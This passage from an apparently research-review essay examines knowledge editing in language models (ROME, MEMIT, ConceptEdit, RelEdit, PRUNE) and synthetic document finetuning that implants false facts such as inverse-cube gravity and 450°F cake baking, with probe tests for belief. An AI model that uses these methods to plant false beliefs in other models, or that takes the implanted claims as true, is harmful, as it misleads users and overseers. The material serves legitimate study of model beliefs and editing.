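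For models that do aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues give a mathematical reason to be coherent, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by adding up their squared differences from 1 for true claims and from 0 for false ones. If a model gives both a claim and its negation a credence of 0.6, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. If it gave each 0.5, its score would be 0.5, which is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth, whichever claims are true.

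This requires a way to measure a model's credences. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could express 80% confidence by giving "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or by writing with certainty "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it", and an edit may change one and not the other. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

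credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree).

If replies such as "yes" have a total probability of 0.3, replies such as "no" have 0.1, and evasive answers have the rest, the credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. They acknowledge that this method works only for models that do not lie.

On this definition, a model can complete a sentence without believing it. The invented language has no questions, so its nearest equivalent to saying yes is calling a sentence true. By that measure, the edit to Grace's university may have raised the model's credence very little, even though the model completed the edited sentence correctly every time. The standard scores only test how a model completes prompts, so it would be useful to also ask GPT-J whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, before and after an edit.

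GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues edited, had learned only to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues consider such models arational rather than irrational, even if they place the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and Paris. The same applies to the 83-million-weight model, which learned from a corpus that Hase and colleagues had deliberately made noisy. Its distance from the ideal reasoner measures how differently it behaves, but does not show that it broke a rule it was subject to.

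If Hofweber and colleagues are right, an edit to GPT-J does not change a belief, however well the edit spreads, and GPT-J does not believe that Paris is in France either. Hase uses Dennett's less demanding definition, under which both the edited and the unedited facts can count as beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues say that an edit to a model that does aim at truth is neither a rational nor an irrational change, because it comes from outside and gives the model no evidence to weigh. But the model's resulting state is still subject to norms of coherence. If the model holds both that the tower is in Rome and that it is in France, its state is defective, whoever caused it. Failing to draw every consequence of an edit is less serious. Hase and colleagues point out that a sensible agent does not spend all its time working out what follows from a surprising observation, because it has other things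 to do.

Even for these models, inconsistency is hard to interpret because they first learned from contradictory text. A contradiction may come from reproducing that text successfully or from failing to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers can control. A simpler experiment would make the same edits to a text-predicting model and to a version of it trained with human feedback to be truthful. If the second model contradicted itself at least as often as the first before the edits, but less often about the edited subjects afterward, that would be some evidence that training for truthfulness makes a model adjust its other answers to a new fact.

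## Redefined concepts: the ConceptEdit tests

Changing Grace Stone Coates's university or the Eiffel Tower's city should not change what words mean, but other edits target a word's meaning directly. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave models new definitions of ordinary nouns, such as defining "publisher" as a very tall building. If such an edit works, it changes the word's meaning for the model, but it is hard to say what counts as working.

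### From the edit to the test question

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ConceptEdit, uses data from DBpedia, a public database that arranges things in a tree of categories. ConceptEdit contains 452 concepts, 8,767 instances (things that fall under the concepts) and 22 superclasses (the broad categories at the top of the tree). Each edit gives one concept the definition of another, from either the same superclass or a different one. For example, "military person" gets the definition of a jockey for an edit within the same superclass, and that of a settlement, "place of any size, in which people live", for one across superclasses.

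One edited concept is "publisher", which the benchmark defines as a company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media. The edit makes the model complete "The definition of publisher is" with "very tall building", the definition of a skyscraper. Victoria University Press is a company, so it is not a publisher under the new definition. The test question is "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?" Two solved examples come before it to show that the answer should be yes or no. The researchers tried to use only instances for which the model had answered yes before the edit.

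Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the instance-change score is

answer before the edit − answer after the edit.

The score is 1 if the model's answer changes from yes to no after the edit, 0 if it stays yes, and −1 if it changes from no to yes. The selection of instances should have ruled out the last case but did not always do so. The published averages correspond to whole numbers out of 452, which suggests that the researchers asked one question per concept and used only a fraction of the 8,767 instances.

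The other new score, concept consistency, rates definitions the model writes in its own words. GPT-4 compares each one with the old and new definitions and gives 1 if it is closer to the new one, −1 if closer to the old one, and 0 if it resembles neither. For "publisher", an edited model would get 1 for writing "a structure with many floors" and −1 for "a firm that issues books". Wang and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4's judgments by hand.

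Wang and colleagues also report a reliability score. To compute it, they give the model the new definition piece by piece and check whether each next token is the one the model considers most likely. A model can therefore get credit for predicting "building" after being given "very tall". In one case the new definition was "the period of time when the sun is visible in the sky", and the model predicted every token correctly. When it wrote freely, however, it defined the concept as the period during which organized baseball games are played. They attribute such differences to the way a model generates text, which includes some random choice among likely tokens. One unlikely choice early in a sentence can lead the model back to the old definition.

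### Reciting a definition and sorting by it

The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned for conversation. The new definitions come from the same superclass as the old ones. The last row shows results for in-context editing, which puts the new definition in the prompt.

| Method | Tokens of the new definition predicted | Own definition closer to the new one | Instance change |
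|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100.0% | 366 of 452 (81%) | 0.66% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 202 of 452 (45%) | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 264 of 452 (58%) | 30.8% |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 302 of 452 (67%) | 3.8% |

The finetuned model is the clearest case of a model reproducing a new definition without applying it. It wrote something like the new definition four times out of five, but its instance change was 0.66%, or three concepts out of 452. When the new definitions came from a different superclass, it reproduced them 75% of the time, and instance change occurred for two concepts.

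The mismatch in ROME's results is smaller than it looks. Its 92% is the share of tokens that the model predicted with help. When the edited model wrote freely, it gave the new definition for fewer than half of the concepts and the old one for 184. It also changed about a third of its judgments about instances. If those changes fell on the same concepts as the new definitions, ROME changed the use of most of the words it managed to redefine. If they fell on other concepts, the model's ability to state a new definition has little to do with its ability to apply it. Wang and colleagues do not report how the two results overlap, so the averages don't show which is the case.

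The ranking of the methods suggests that reciting a new definition and sorting instances by it are separate. Finetuning produced the most new definitions and changed the fewest judgments about instances, while ROME did the reverse. The effect also depends on the model. Finetuning changed 19% of judgments in GPT-J and none in Mistral 7B, where ROME changed 11%.

Wang and colleagues applied causal tracing to the concept "publisher". When the prompt contained both the instance and the concept, attention in the early layers had large effects on the answer, and ROME does not change attention. They suggest that this may explain why such edits change definitions more easily than judgments about instances. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results do not predict where edits succeed, which weakens this explanation.

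In the last row of the table, the prompt included "Definition of publisher: very tall building", yet the model still sorted nearly everything as before. This complicates any conclusion about edits. Either the model can fail to apply a new definition even when it is in the prompt, or the test is a poor way to detect that a model has accepted one. The solved examples sort by ordinary usage, which may encourage the model to ignore the definition above them. Prompts have more influence in other tasks. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gave models definitions of the labels for tasks such as classifying texts about mental health. When these definitions conflicted with what the models had learned in training, the models generally followed the definitions.

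### Losing old members and gaining new ones

A concept with a new definition should lose its old instances and gain new ones, but ConceptEdit does not test for the gain. Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) added that test in *RelEdit*, using the same 452 concepts. (This is a different team from the one that edited the capital of Canada.) In their example, an edit gives "island" the definition "Athlete who plays American football". The model should then classify the footballer Adam Bisnowaty as an island and no longer classify Saba Island as one. Other questions, such as whether Salyut 6 is a space station, check that unrelated judgments stay the same.

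The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B, again with definitions from the same superclass. MICE is Niu and colleagues' own method, a counterpart of MeLLo for definitions.

| Method | Old instances dropped | New instances accepted | Unrelated judgments unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 15.9% | 11.1% | 90.5% |
| ROME | 40.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 34.1% | 25.7% | 91.2% |
| Definition in the prompt | 6.9% | 38.5% | 89.8% |
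| MICE | 18.3% | 45.6% | 93.2% |

After ROME edits, the model stopped counting 41% of the old instances as examples of the concept, but it accepted only 19% of the new ones. Niu and colleagues do not say how many of the new instances the unedited model would have accepted, so the edits may account for less than 19%. For many concepts, ROME seems to have weakened the word's old use without giving it the new one. The edits mainly affected the edited words, since over 90% of unrelated judgments stayed the same. Of the four readings, the one that fits these words best is that they have no determinate content, although a few questions per word are weak evidence for that.

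The missing baseline makes the results for other models hard to interpret. In Mistral 7B, finetuning barely installed the new definitions, with 36% of tokens correct, and the model lost no old instances. Yet it accepted 51% of the new instances, probably because it answers yes to about half of such questions anyway. So only part of the 78% it accepts after a ROME edit is evidence of a new meaning.

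When the prompt stated the new definition, LLaMA-2-7B accepted many new instances but kept nearly all the old ones, the opposite of ROME's effect. People often do the same when they hear an unfamiliar definition of a familiar word, concluding that the word has two senses, as "bank" does. RelEdit would count keeping the old instances as a failure. Niu and colleagues left out words with several meanings because, they argue, existing editing methods overwrite a word's old meaning and so cannot handle them. The prompt results suggest that adding a sense should be scored separately.

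Niu and colleagues also had the model name some instances of the new concept, then edited these in along with the definition. This improved the scores for both old and new instances, as ChainEdit's extra edits had done for facts, but again the model may have learned a list instead of applying the definition. Memorising a list would help less with the task in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where the model has to recognise the edited concept in new pictures instead of sorting names it may know.

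### Many redefinitions in one model

In these experiments, the researchers restored the model after each edit. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied ROME to LLaMA-2 7B repeatedly without restoring it. They traced the damage from repeated edits to the condition number of the edited matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector divided by the smallest. Each edit adds to the matrix and the largest factor grows, so small differences between inputs come to have large effects on outputs.

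Their remedy, PRUNE, adds up all the updates and shrinks the stretching factors (called singular values) that exceed the largest one in the original matrix. If s is such a factor and m is the largest original one, PRUNE replaces s with

log(s) − log(m) + m,

where the base of the logarithm sets how strong the restraint is. With base 2, m = 16 and s = 64, the new factor is 6 − 4 + 16 = 18.

The table shows what happened when they redefined concepts from ConceptEdit one after another. Token accuracy covers all the definitions inserted so far.

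| Edits in a row | ROME: token accuracy | ROME: instance change | ROME with PRUNE: token accuracy | ROME with PRUNE: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 25% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 12% | 56.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 10% | 46.2% | 20% |
| 200 | 10.1% | −9.0% | 35.8% | 32% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ROME mainly changes a concept's definition and leaves its relation to its instances alone. The figures for 20 edits give this some support, although 25% of 20 concepts is only five. The later rows are weak evidence about concepts. After 200 edits the model had lost most of the new definitions and scored zero on arithmetic word problems, so the negative instance change probably comes from a broken model answering yes and no almost at random.

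The PRUNE column shows a weakness in the instance-change score. Instance change was highest, at 32%, when the model retained the fewest new definitions. A model that had forgotten both the old and new definitions of "publisher" might also deny that Victoria University Press is one, and it would get the same score as a model that had adopted the new meaning. To measure redefinition, a score must require the model to both reject old instances and accept new ones for the same word.

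### What a definition shows about a concept

If the way a speaker uses a word fixes its meaning, finetuning has not changed the LLaMA model's concept of a publisher. The model calls the same companies publishers as before and says "very tall building" only when a prompt asks for the definition, which fits the verbal-habit reading well. The habit is fairly general, because the model also predicted 90% of the definition's tokens after twenty rewordings such as "When we refer to publisher, we are talking about", but all of these ask for a definition.

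However, people often misstate the definitions of words they use well, and we don't conclude that their words are meaningless. A cook may say that soup is a hot liquid food, but still call gazpacho a soup and not call coffee one. She understands "soup" as everyone else does but has a false belief about its definition. The finetuned model could likewise have an ordinary concept of a publisher and a new, false belief about the dictionary definition of the word. That would be a kind of belief change, though not the intended one.

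The cook's definition, unlike the model's, is nearly right, and she will correct it as soon as someone mentions gazpacho, because she can see that it conflicts with how she uses the word. The model's new definition of "publisher", "very tall building", excludes nearly every publisher. An experimenter could test whether the model would also correct itself by asking whether Victoria University Press is a very tall building and, if it says no, asking again for the definition of "publisher". If the model withdraws the new definition, it has connected the definition with its use of the word. If it repeats the definition, that strengthens the case that giving the definition is only a habit. Neither benchmark includes such a question.

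Unedited models also define words in one way and use them in another, so a gap between defining and using a word does not by itself show that an edit went wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but, having done so, often failed to classify examples, produce their own or edit a given one correctly. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which models can tell when a technical term appears in the wrong context but cannot reliably judge whether a definition of it is correct.

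The finetuned model's gap differs, though, from that of a model that defines a concept correctly but misclassifies examples, and so makes mistakes by its own standard. The finetuned model judges instances consistently, according to the old meaning it had mastered before the edit, and only the definition it states departs from that meaning.

### Stipulating a use or reporting a fact

The instance change metric makes sense only if the sentence "The definition of publisher is very tall building" introduces a new use of the word, but the sentence could just as well report a discovery about publishers. Astronomers introduced a new use of "planet" in 2006, when they adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. By contrast, when people learned that whales are mammals, they changed their definition of "whale" but kept applying the word to the same animals, with new beliefs about each of them.

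Suppose a model takes the publisher sentence as a report of this second kind. It should still say that Victoria University Press is a publisher, but it should now also believe that the press is a very tall building. Its instance change would be zero, so ConceptEdit would record a complete failure even though the model's beliefs had changed thoroughly. Asking whether the press is very tall would reveal the change. A model that answers yes has drawn a consequence from the definition, so here the question tests something other than the cook's kind of self-correction.

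RelEdit's questions about new instances are fairer because the correct answers do not depend on how the model interprets the new definition. If the definition of "island" is "Athlete who plays American football", then Adam Bisnowaty is an island, whether the definition changes what the word means or describes what islands have always been. LLaMA-2-7B accepted few such instances after edits to its weights, which counts against both interpretations. But RelEdit used a weaker form of finetuning, which installed only 47% of the tokens of the new definitions, and ConceptEdit did not ask its more thoroughly finetuned model about new instances.

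An editor could avoid the ambiguity by training the network on more than a bare definition. One set of training sentences might say that people have agreed to use "publisher" for tall buildings from now on, and another that surveyors have found every publisher to be a tall building. Comparing the results would be informative only if the network treats the two kinds of sentence differently.

### Training on definitions and on contradictions

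In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) set out to study this difference, which he describes in terms of Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgments. He trained two sets of LoRA weights, called adapters, for Llama-3.1-8B. The analytic adapter learned from 950 tautologies and definitions, such as "If it is raining, it is raining" and "Every dog is a canine". The synthetic adapter learned from 110 sentences asserting that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle.

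The second set contains contradictions rather than ordinary facts, because nothing can be both a square and a circle. Training on it still changed the model's answers substantially. Amouhadi questioned each version of the model 500 times about Artifact Alpha, for example by asking whether it is a square, a circle or both. The unmodified model suggested a shape that combines the two, such as a cylinder, in 9.0% of trials, and the model with the synthetic adapter did so in 1.0%. The unmodified model named just one of the two shapes in 3.6% of trials, compared with 30.8% for the model with the synthetic adapter. He interprets this as the loss of an ability to resolve contradictions. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to repeat the words "square" and "circle" and became less likely to mention anything else. Either way, the result concerns training on contradictions. The paper gives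 no corresponding figures for the analytic adapter, so it does not compare how training on definitions and training on facts affect the model's behaviour.

Amouhadi compared the three versions of the model internally by recording the last layer's vector at the end of each of seven prompts, which gave 21 vectors of 4,096 numbers. He reduced each vector to the three directions along which the vectors varied most. A simple classifier trained on six of the prompts then identified which version had produced each vector for the remaining prompt, and it was right every time. He chose the number of directions to maximise this accuracy.

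The adapters differed in much more than the kind of sentence they learned from. The analytic one had nearly nine times as many sentences and went through them three times. The synthetic one trained for 50 steps at a learning rate ten times as high, so each step could change the weights far more. Two adapters trained so differently would probably be distinguishable even if both had learned from the same kind of sentence. The classifier identifies which adapter is active, but showing that a network represents "true by definition" differently from "true as it happens" would take a different design.

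Such a design would use invented words and keep everything else equal. For half of the words, the training text would give a property as part of the definition ("A dorvel is, by definition, a stool with three legs"). For the other half, it would give the same kind of property as a fact ("Every dorvel made so far has had three legs"). A second copy of the model would be trained with the halves swapped, so that no word's sound or spelling could explain the result. The experimenter would then ask each model whether a four-legged stool from the same workshop could be a dorvel. A model that had learned the difference should answer no for the words it learned by definition and yes for the others. The experimenter could also train a classifier to detect the difference in the model's internal vectors, provided the classifier is tested on words that were not in its training data.

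## Cakes at 450°F and inverse-cube gravity

The edits described so far insert a statement without showing the model how it connects to everything else. Synthetic document finetuning includes those connections in the training text. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports set in a world where a false claim is true, and experimenters train another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compares this method with prompting and AlphaEdit to test whether models believe the implanted claims or only repeat them.

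They call their measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like the facts a model learned in its original training. A deeply believed fact should affect related tasks that don't mention it, and it should survive scrutiny and direct challenge. The model should also represent statements of it internally the way it represents statements of ordinary truths.

The experiments used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

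| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
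| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

The egregious grade also includes the claim that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. This claim contradicts far less of what a model knows than a new law of gravity does, so averages over this grade mix easy cases with hard ones. On one of the group's measures, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted how successfully the claim was implanted, with an r² near 0.6.

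### Three ways to implant a fact

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description settles questions that a bare edit leaves open, such as whether an inverse-cube law would change the length of the year. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers implanted one fact at a time into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

For the prompting method, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 20 instructions to convince the target model of the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which limits an edit to directions that the target model's other facts hardly use, they broke each description into single claims with a subject and an object, such as an optimal cake temperature that changes from 350°F to 450°F. A short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Claims that made sense alone tended to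 be long, and long phrases blurred the key that the edit relies on.

For synthetic document finetuning, a language model planned types of document, then ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the texts. The final corpus had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per fact to generate. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because models trained on the synthetic documents alone brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations. They also put the same tag at the top of every synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. The model could then learn to associate the fact with the tag, and it mentioned the fact less often elsewhere. In smaller runs, models usually came to believe a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in the egregious facts kept increasing with more.

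### The cake edit in use

If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, the belief should affect its work. To test this, Slocum and colleagues asked models for control software for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They asked about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning any baking temperature. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since ovens that run 100 degrees hotter should wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers it rated ambiguous.

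Across the 24 facts, prompted and document-trained models both used the implanted facts in all three kinds of question, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. But on practical tasks such as the oven software, even prompting and document training worked less well for the egregious facts, which include the cake fact.

The scoring favours models that mention the fact over models that reason from it without saying so. For rough estimates, the judge's instructions require specific claims from the false story, and an assumption that is only directionally consistent with it doesn't count. A model that budgeted for shorter oven lives without giving a temperature might get no credit. The opposite problem appears with a fact about traders who unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios. When asked for the tuition income of certain graduate programmes, the document-trained model cited the invented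 research as a reason for student demand, but then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350, a calculation that doesn't visibly depend on the research.

The scrutiny tests are more convincing. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Document-trained models changed their answers only slightly, whereas prompted models often went back to the truth. In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions, but the document-trained models usually held their position and argued back. They resisted less on the egregious facts.

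Extra thinking time made little difference either. The researchers implanted six facts, including the one about cakes, into Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers. They asked it to think critically, in some runs for up to 30 steps or about 1,200 tokens, but no method consistently reduced its belief in the implanted facts. In one cake transcript, the model considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and still chose 450°F.

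That answer resembles a belief more than anything the Eiffel Tower edits produced. After a ROME edit, the old answer returns when the prompt changes, and the model shows no sign of noticing the conflict. Here the model attributes the old answer to other people and rejects it. The transcript is also evidence against a change in the meaning of "cake", because the model treats the two temperatures as rival answers to the same question about the same food. However, this is a single example, and models reversed an early position in at most about 10% of reasoning traces, so the model may have kept to its initial position.

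Document-trained models gave the implanted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although every training document was in English. By contrast, Thibodeau's edit to "cheese" left "fromage" unchanged, and Qin and colleagues' edits to Baichuan carried over poorly between Chinese and English. A 70-billion-weight model probably links languages better than GPT-2 does, so the method probably explains only part of the difference. When a wrong answer would harm someone, a model instructed to pretend that a false fact was true gave it up much more often than a document-trained model did, at least for subtle facts and recent events. This test resembles the case in which Mrs T has to press the right button to save her husband. We more readily credit people with a belief if they act on it when they have something to lose.

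A sharper test of the cake belief would be to ask the model about a baker who sets an oven to 350°F without knowing that it runs 100 degrees too hot. If the model predicts a burnt crust, it still has the old knowledge of what 450°F does to a cake. A model that has revised its beliefs should predict a good cake. Asking the same question about biscuits would serve as a control, showing whether the model now expects all baking to go well at 450°F.

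### Edited models that return to the old answer

When AlphaEdit failed, it often installed one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest. The model edited on the Kansas vote gave the correct result, that voters had defeated the amendment, when the researchers warned it that it might hold a false belief.

Edits to single facts can fail in the same way. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is added before the prompt. In the paper's example, a ROME edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if it is first asked whether Joe Biden is the president.

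They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. In each case, efficacy on the same edits was 100%.

| Method | Old answer after Wikipedia summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
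| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These percentages overstate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing. But they do show that edits can score perfectly on efficacy and still be superficial.

The researchers then traced what the added text does inside the model. In the earlier layers, at the last token of the subject, it held back the new answer but did not make the old one more prominent than the new. Later, certain attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent of these heads in the ROME-edited model, the probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6% and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the heads were responsible for part of the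 effect.

They went further by splitting each head's output into simpler pieces. The matrix that produces the output, W, can be written as a sum of terms uᵢσᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors and σᵢ is a number. For an input x, the head then adds

Wx = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …, with λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx.

The vectors uᵢ are fixed, and the input only determines how much of each one the head adds. When the most influential 5% of these vectors in one layer 27 head were combined and translated into words, the top five candidates included the old answer in 64.4% of cases and the new answer in 4.6%. Removing such vectors from the model lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%.

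Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. This would fit a suspicion raised by Hase and colleagues' work on tracing, that an edit in a lower layer leaves the old association intact in higher layers. But all three kinds of opening text concern the old answer, and two of them state it outright. Some attention heads copy words from earlier in a prompt, and a head that copied "Biden" would produce these results without storing anything about presidents. A control prompt could ask whether Barack Obama is the president. If the edited model then completed the sentence with "Obama", copying would explain the effect. If it returned to the old answer only when the prompt named Biden, there would be stronger evidence that the old fact survived. Either way, a person who accepted that Trump had replaced Biden would answer "no" to the question about Biden and keep the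 new belief.

### A new law of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In the implanted version, r³ replaces r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, and Newton published this law in 1687. Slocum and colleagues report that the document-trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and that the law affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. When they asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

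A physicist who accepted the new law would have to revise a great deal. For a planet moving in a circle around a Sun of mass M, the inverse-cube law requires v²/r = GM/r³, so the speed v is √(GM)/r and the planet's year is

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√(GM).

Under inverse-cube gravity, a planet's year is proportional to r², where r is its distance from the Sun, whereas under Newton's law it is proportional to r^1.5. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the Earth's year stays the same, the new law makes the Martian year 1.52² ≈ 2.3 Earth years, while Newton's law gives about 1.9, the observed value. Orbits would also be unstable, so the slightest push would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. One could instead keep Mars's observed year and suppose that an unknown force makes up the difference.

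The size of this disturbance is one reason to suspect a change of meaning. Students learn "gravity", "mass" and "force" together with the laws that connect them, and nobody fully defines the words without those laws. A molecularist could say that the inverse-square law is a meaning-constitutive inference, at least for physicists. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued similarly that "mass" in Einstein's physics means something different from "mass" in Newton's. On this view, a model that calculates with an inverse-cube law is using Newton's word for some other force rather than disagreeing with him about gravity, so what it says may not contradict what it said before training. Nobody would make the same claim about cakes, because 350°F isn't part of what "cake" means.

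In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut could not get Newton's law to predict the motion of the Moon's orbit, so he proposed adding a term that falls off with the fourth power of distance. Others disputed the proposal, and Clairaut withdrew it after finding that his approximations had caused the mismatch. If the inverse-square law were part of the meaning of "gravity", he would have been talking about something else, and his opponents would have had nothing to dispute. It is more natural to say that they disagreed about the same force, the one that makes apples fall and keeps the Moon near the Earth. If "gravity" refers to that force in the way Kripke thinks names refer to their bearers, anyone can be wrong about how it varies with distance. The implanted story also uses the word for the force Newton wrote about.

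A defender of the meaning-change view may answer that Clairaut proposed a small correction, whereas the inverse-cube law changes nearly everything that follows from "gravity". This answer is awkward for anyone who measures belief by propagation, because the more consequences the model draws from the new law, the more the word's conceptual role changes. If the model drew hardly any, the role would stay nearly the same, but there would be little reason to credit it with a belief.

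The rest of the word's use plausibly determines whether "gravity" still refers to gravity. If the model's outputs still describe gravity as acting between any two masses, pulling dropped cups to the floor and being weaker on the Moon, then the word still refers to gravity and the model has a false belief about it. An experimenter could check these claims alongside the Martian year.

The model's behaviour is also evidence that "gravity" has not changed its meaning. If the word now meant a force that obeys an inverse-cube law, the model would have no reason to call that law false when it criticises a text, unless the old meaning returned for that task only. Lewis's picture of fragmented belief fits better, because one fragment can guide the model when it solves problems and another when it judges what someone else has written.

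Someone can use a law in calculations while disbelieving it. An engineer may plan a satellite's orbit with Newton's law and, when asked, say that the law is not exactly true because general relativity has replaced it. Slocum and colleagues' request to find what is false encourages the model to find something, but the request alone doesn't produce a retraction. After the same request, the model trained on the Kansas story quibbled about a detail of the abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. When the researchers set the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor documents produced high belief in the egregious facts. The gravity edit therefore produced at most an in-between belief.

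Another claim on the list, that 2 + 2 has different results in different places, is a better candidate for a change of meaning. Someone who says that 2 + 2 is 4 in Leeds and 5 in Lisbon seems to mean something other than addition by "+". If the words keep their usual meanings, no discovery about Lisbon could make the sentence true, although Quine would object that even arithmetic is open to revision. If a model consistently used "+" in this way, we would have more reason to reinterpret the sign than to credit the model with a belief about Lisbon.

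### What internal tests can detect

Behaviour alone can't exclude a model that has learned to act as if a fact were true. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe takes the vector h at the end of a statement and computes

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. They trained it at layer 35 of the 70-billion-weight model on 200 true and false statements about people, companies and other things in DBpedia. They then applied it to pairs of statements, such as one giving gravity an inverse-square law and one giving it an inverse-cube law. A pair counted as implanted only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

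Both prompted models and models trained on documents usually passed this test, except on the most egregious facts. Passing can't be enough for belief, because the prompted models abandoned the fact when someone told them to scrutinise it. The probe may detect what a model treats as true in the current conversation, including what it is only supposing.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any straight-line boundary could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Some of the true facts came from synthetic documents, so the probe could not succeed merely by recognising the style of the training text. It still identified most of the false facts.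 It missed only document-trained facts in the two most plausible grades, namely all those set after the model's training data ends and three of the five set before.

The model represented the obviously false facts differently from ordinary knowledge, but the difference need not be disbelief. Slocum and colleagues broke a similar probe's direction into recognisable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into separate parts. Some features that counted towards "false" responded to conspiracy theories and to wrong claims about geography. Another responded to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at nearly the speed of light. Features for normal or cautious things counted towards "true". The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly have learned to detect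 facts that were presented as surprising in their documents. The feature for hypotheticals is a bigger problem for the view that editing changes beliefs, because it suggests that the model may store some implanted facts as it stores imagined situations.

None of these probes can distinguish a new belief from a new word meaning. If "gravity" had a new meaning, "gravity follows an inverse-cube law" would be true under that meaning, and the model would presumably represent it as true. The probes provide evidence only about whether the model has more than a verbal habit.

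Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different internal test on Qwen3-8B, a newer but much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and expresses it as words. They measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared in the lens's output while a model answered. These words appeared when the original model was given a false fact in the prompt. In a model trained on documents about that fact, the fact no longer triggered them, but other false facts still did. Training had changed how the model handled that fact without removing its general reaction to falsehoods.

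### Belief, or a story with its consequences written in

The documents state many of the consequences that the tests later cover. Some of the 40,000 texts about a world where cakes bake at 450°F may well discuss kitchen safety or wear on ovens. A correct answer about either could then be memorised, as with ChainEdit's extra edits.

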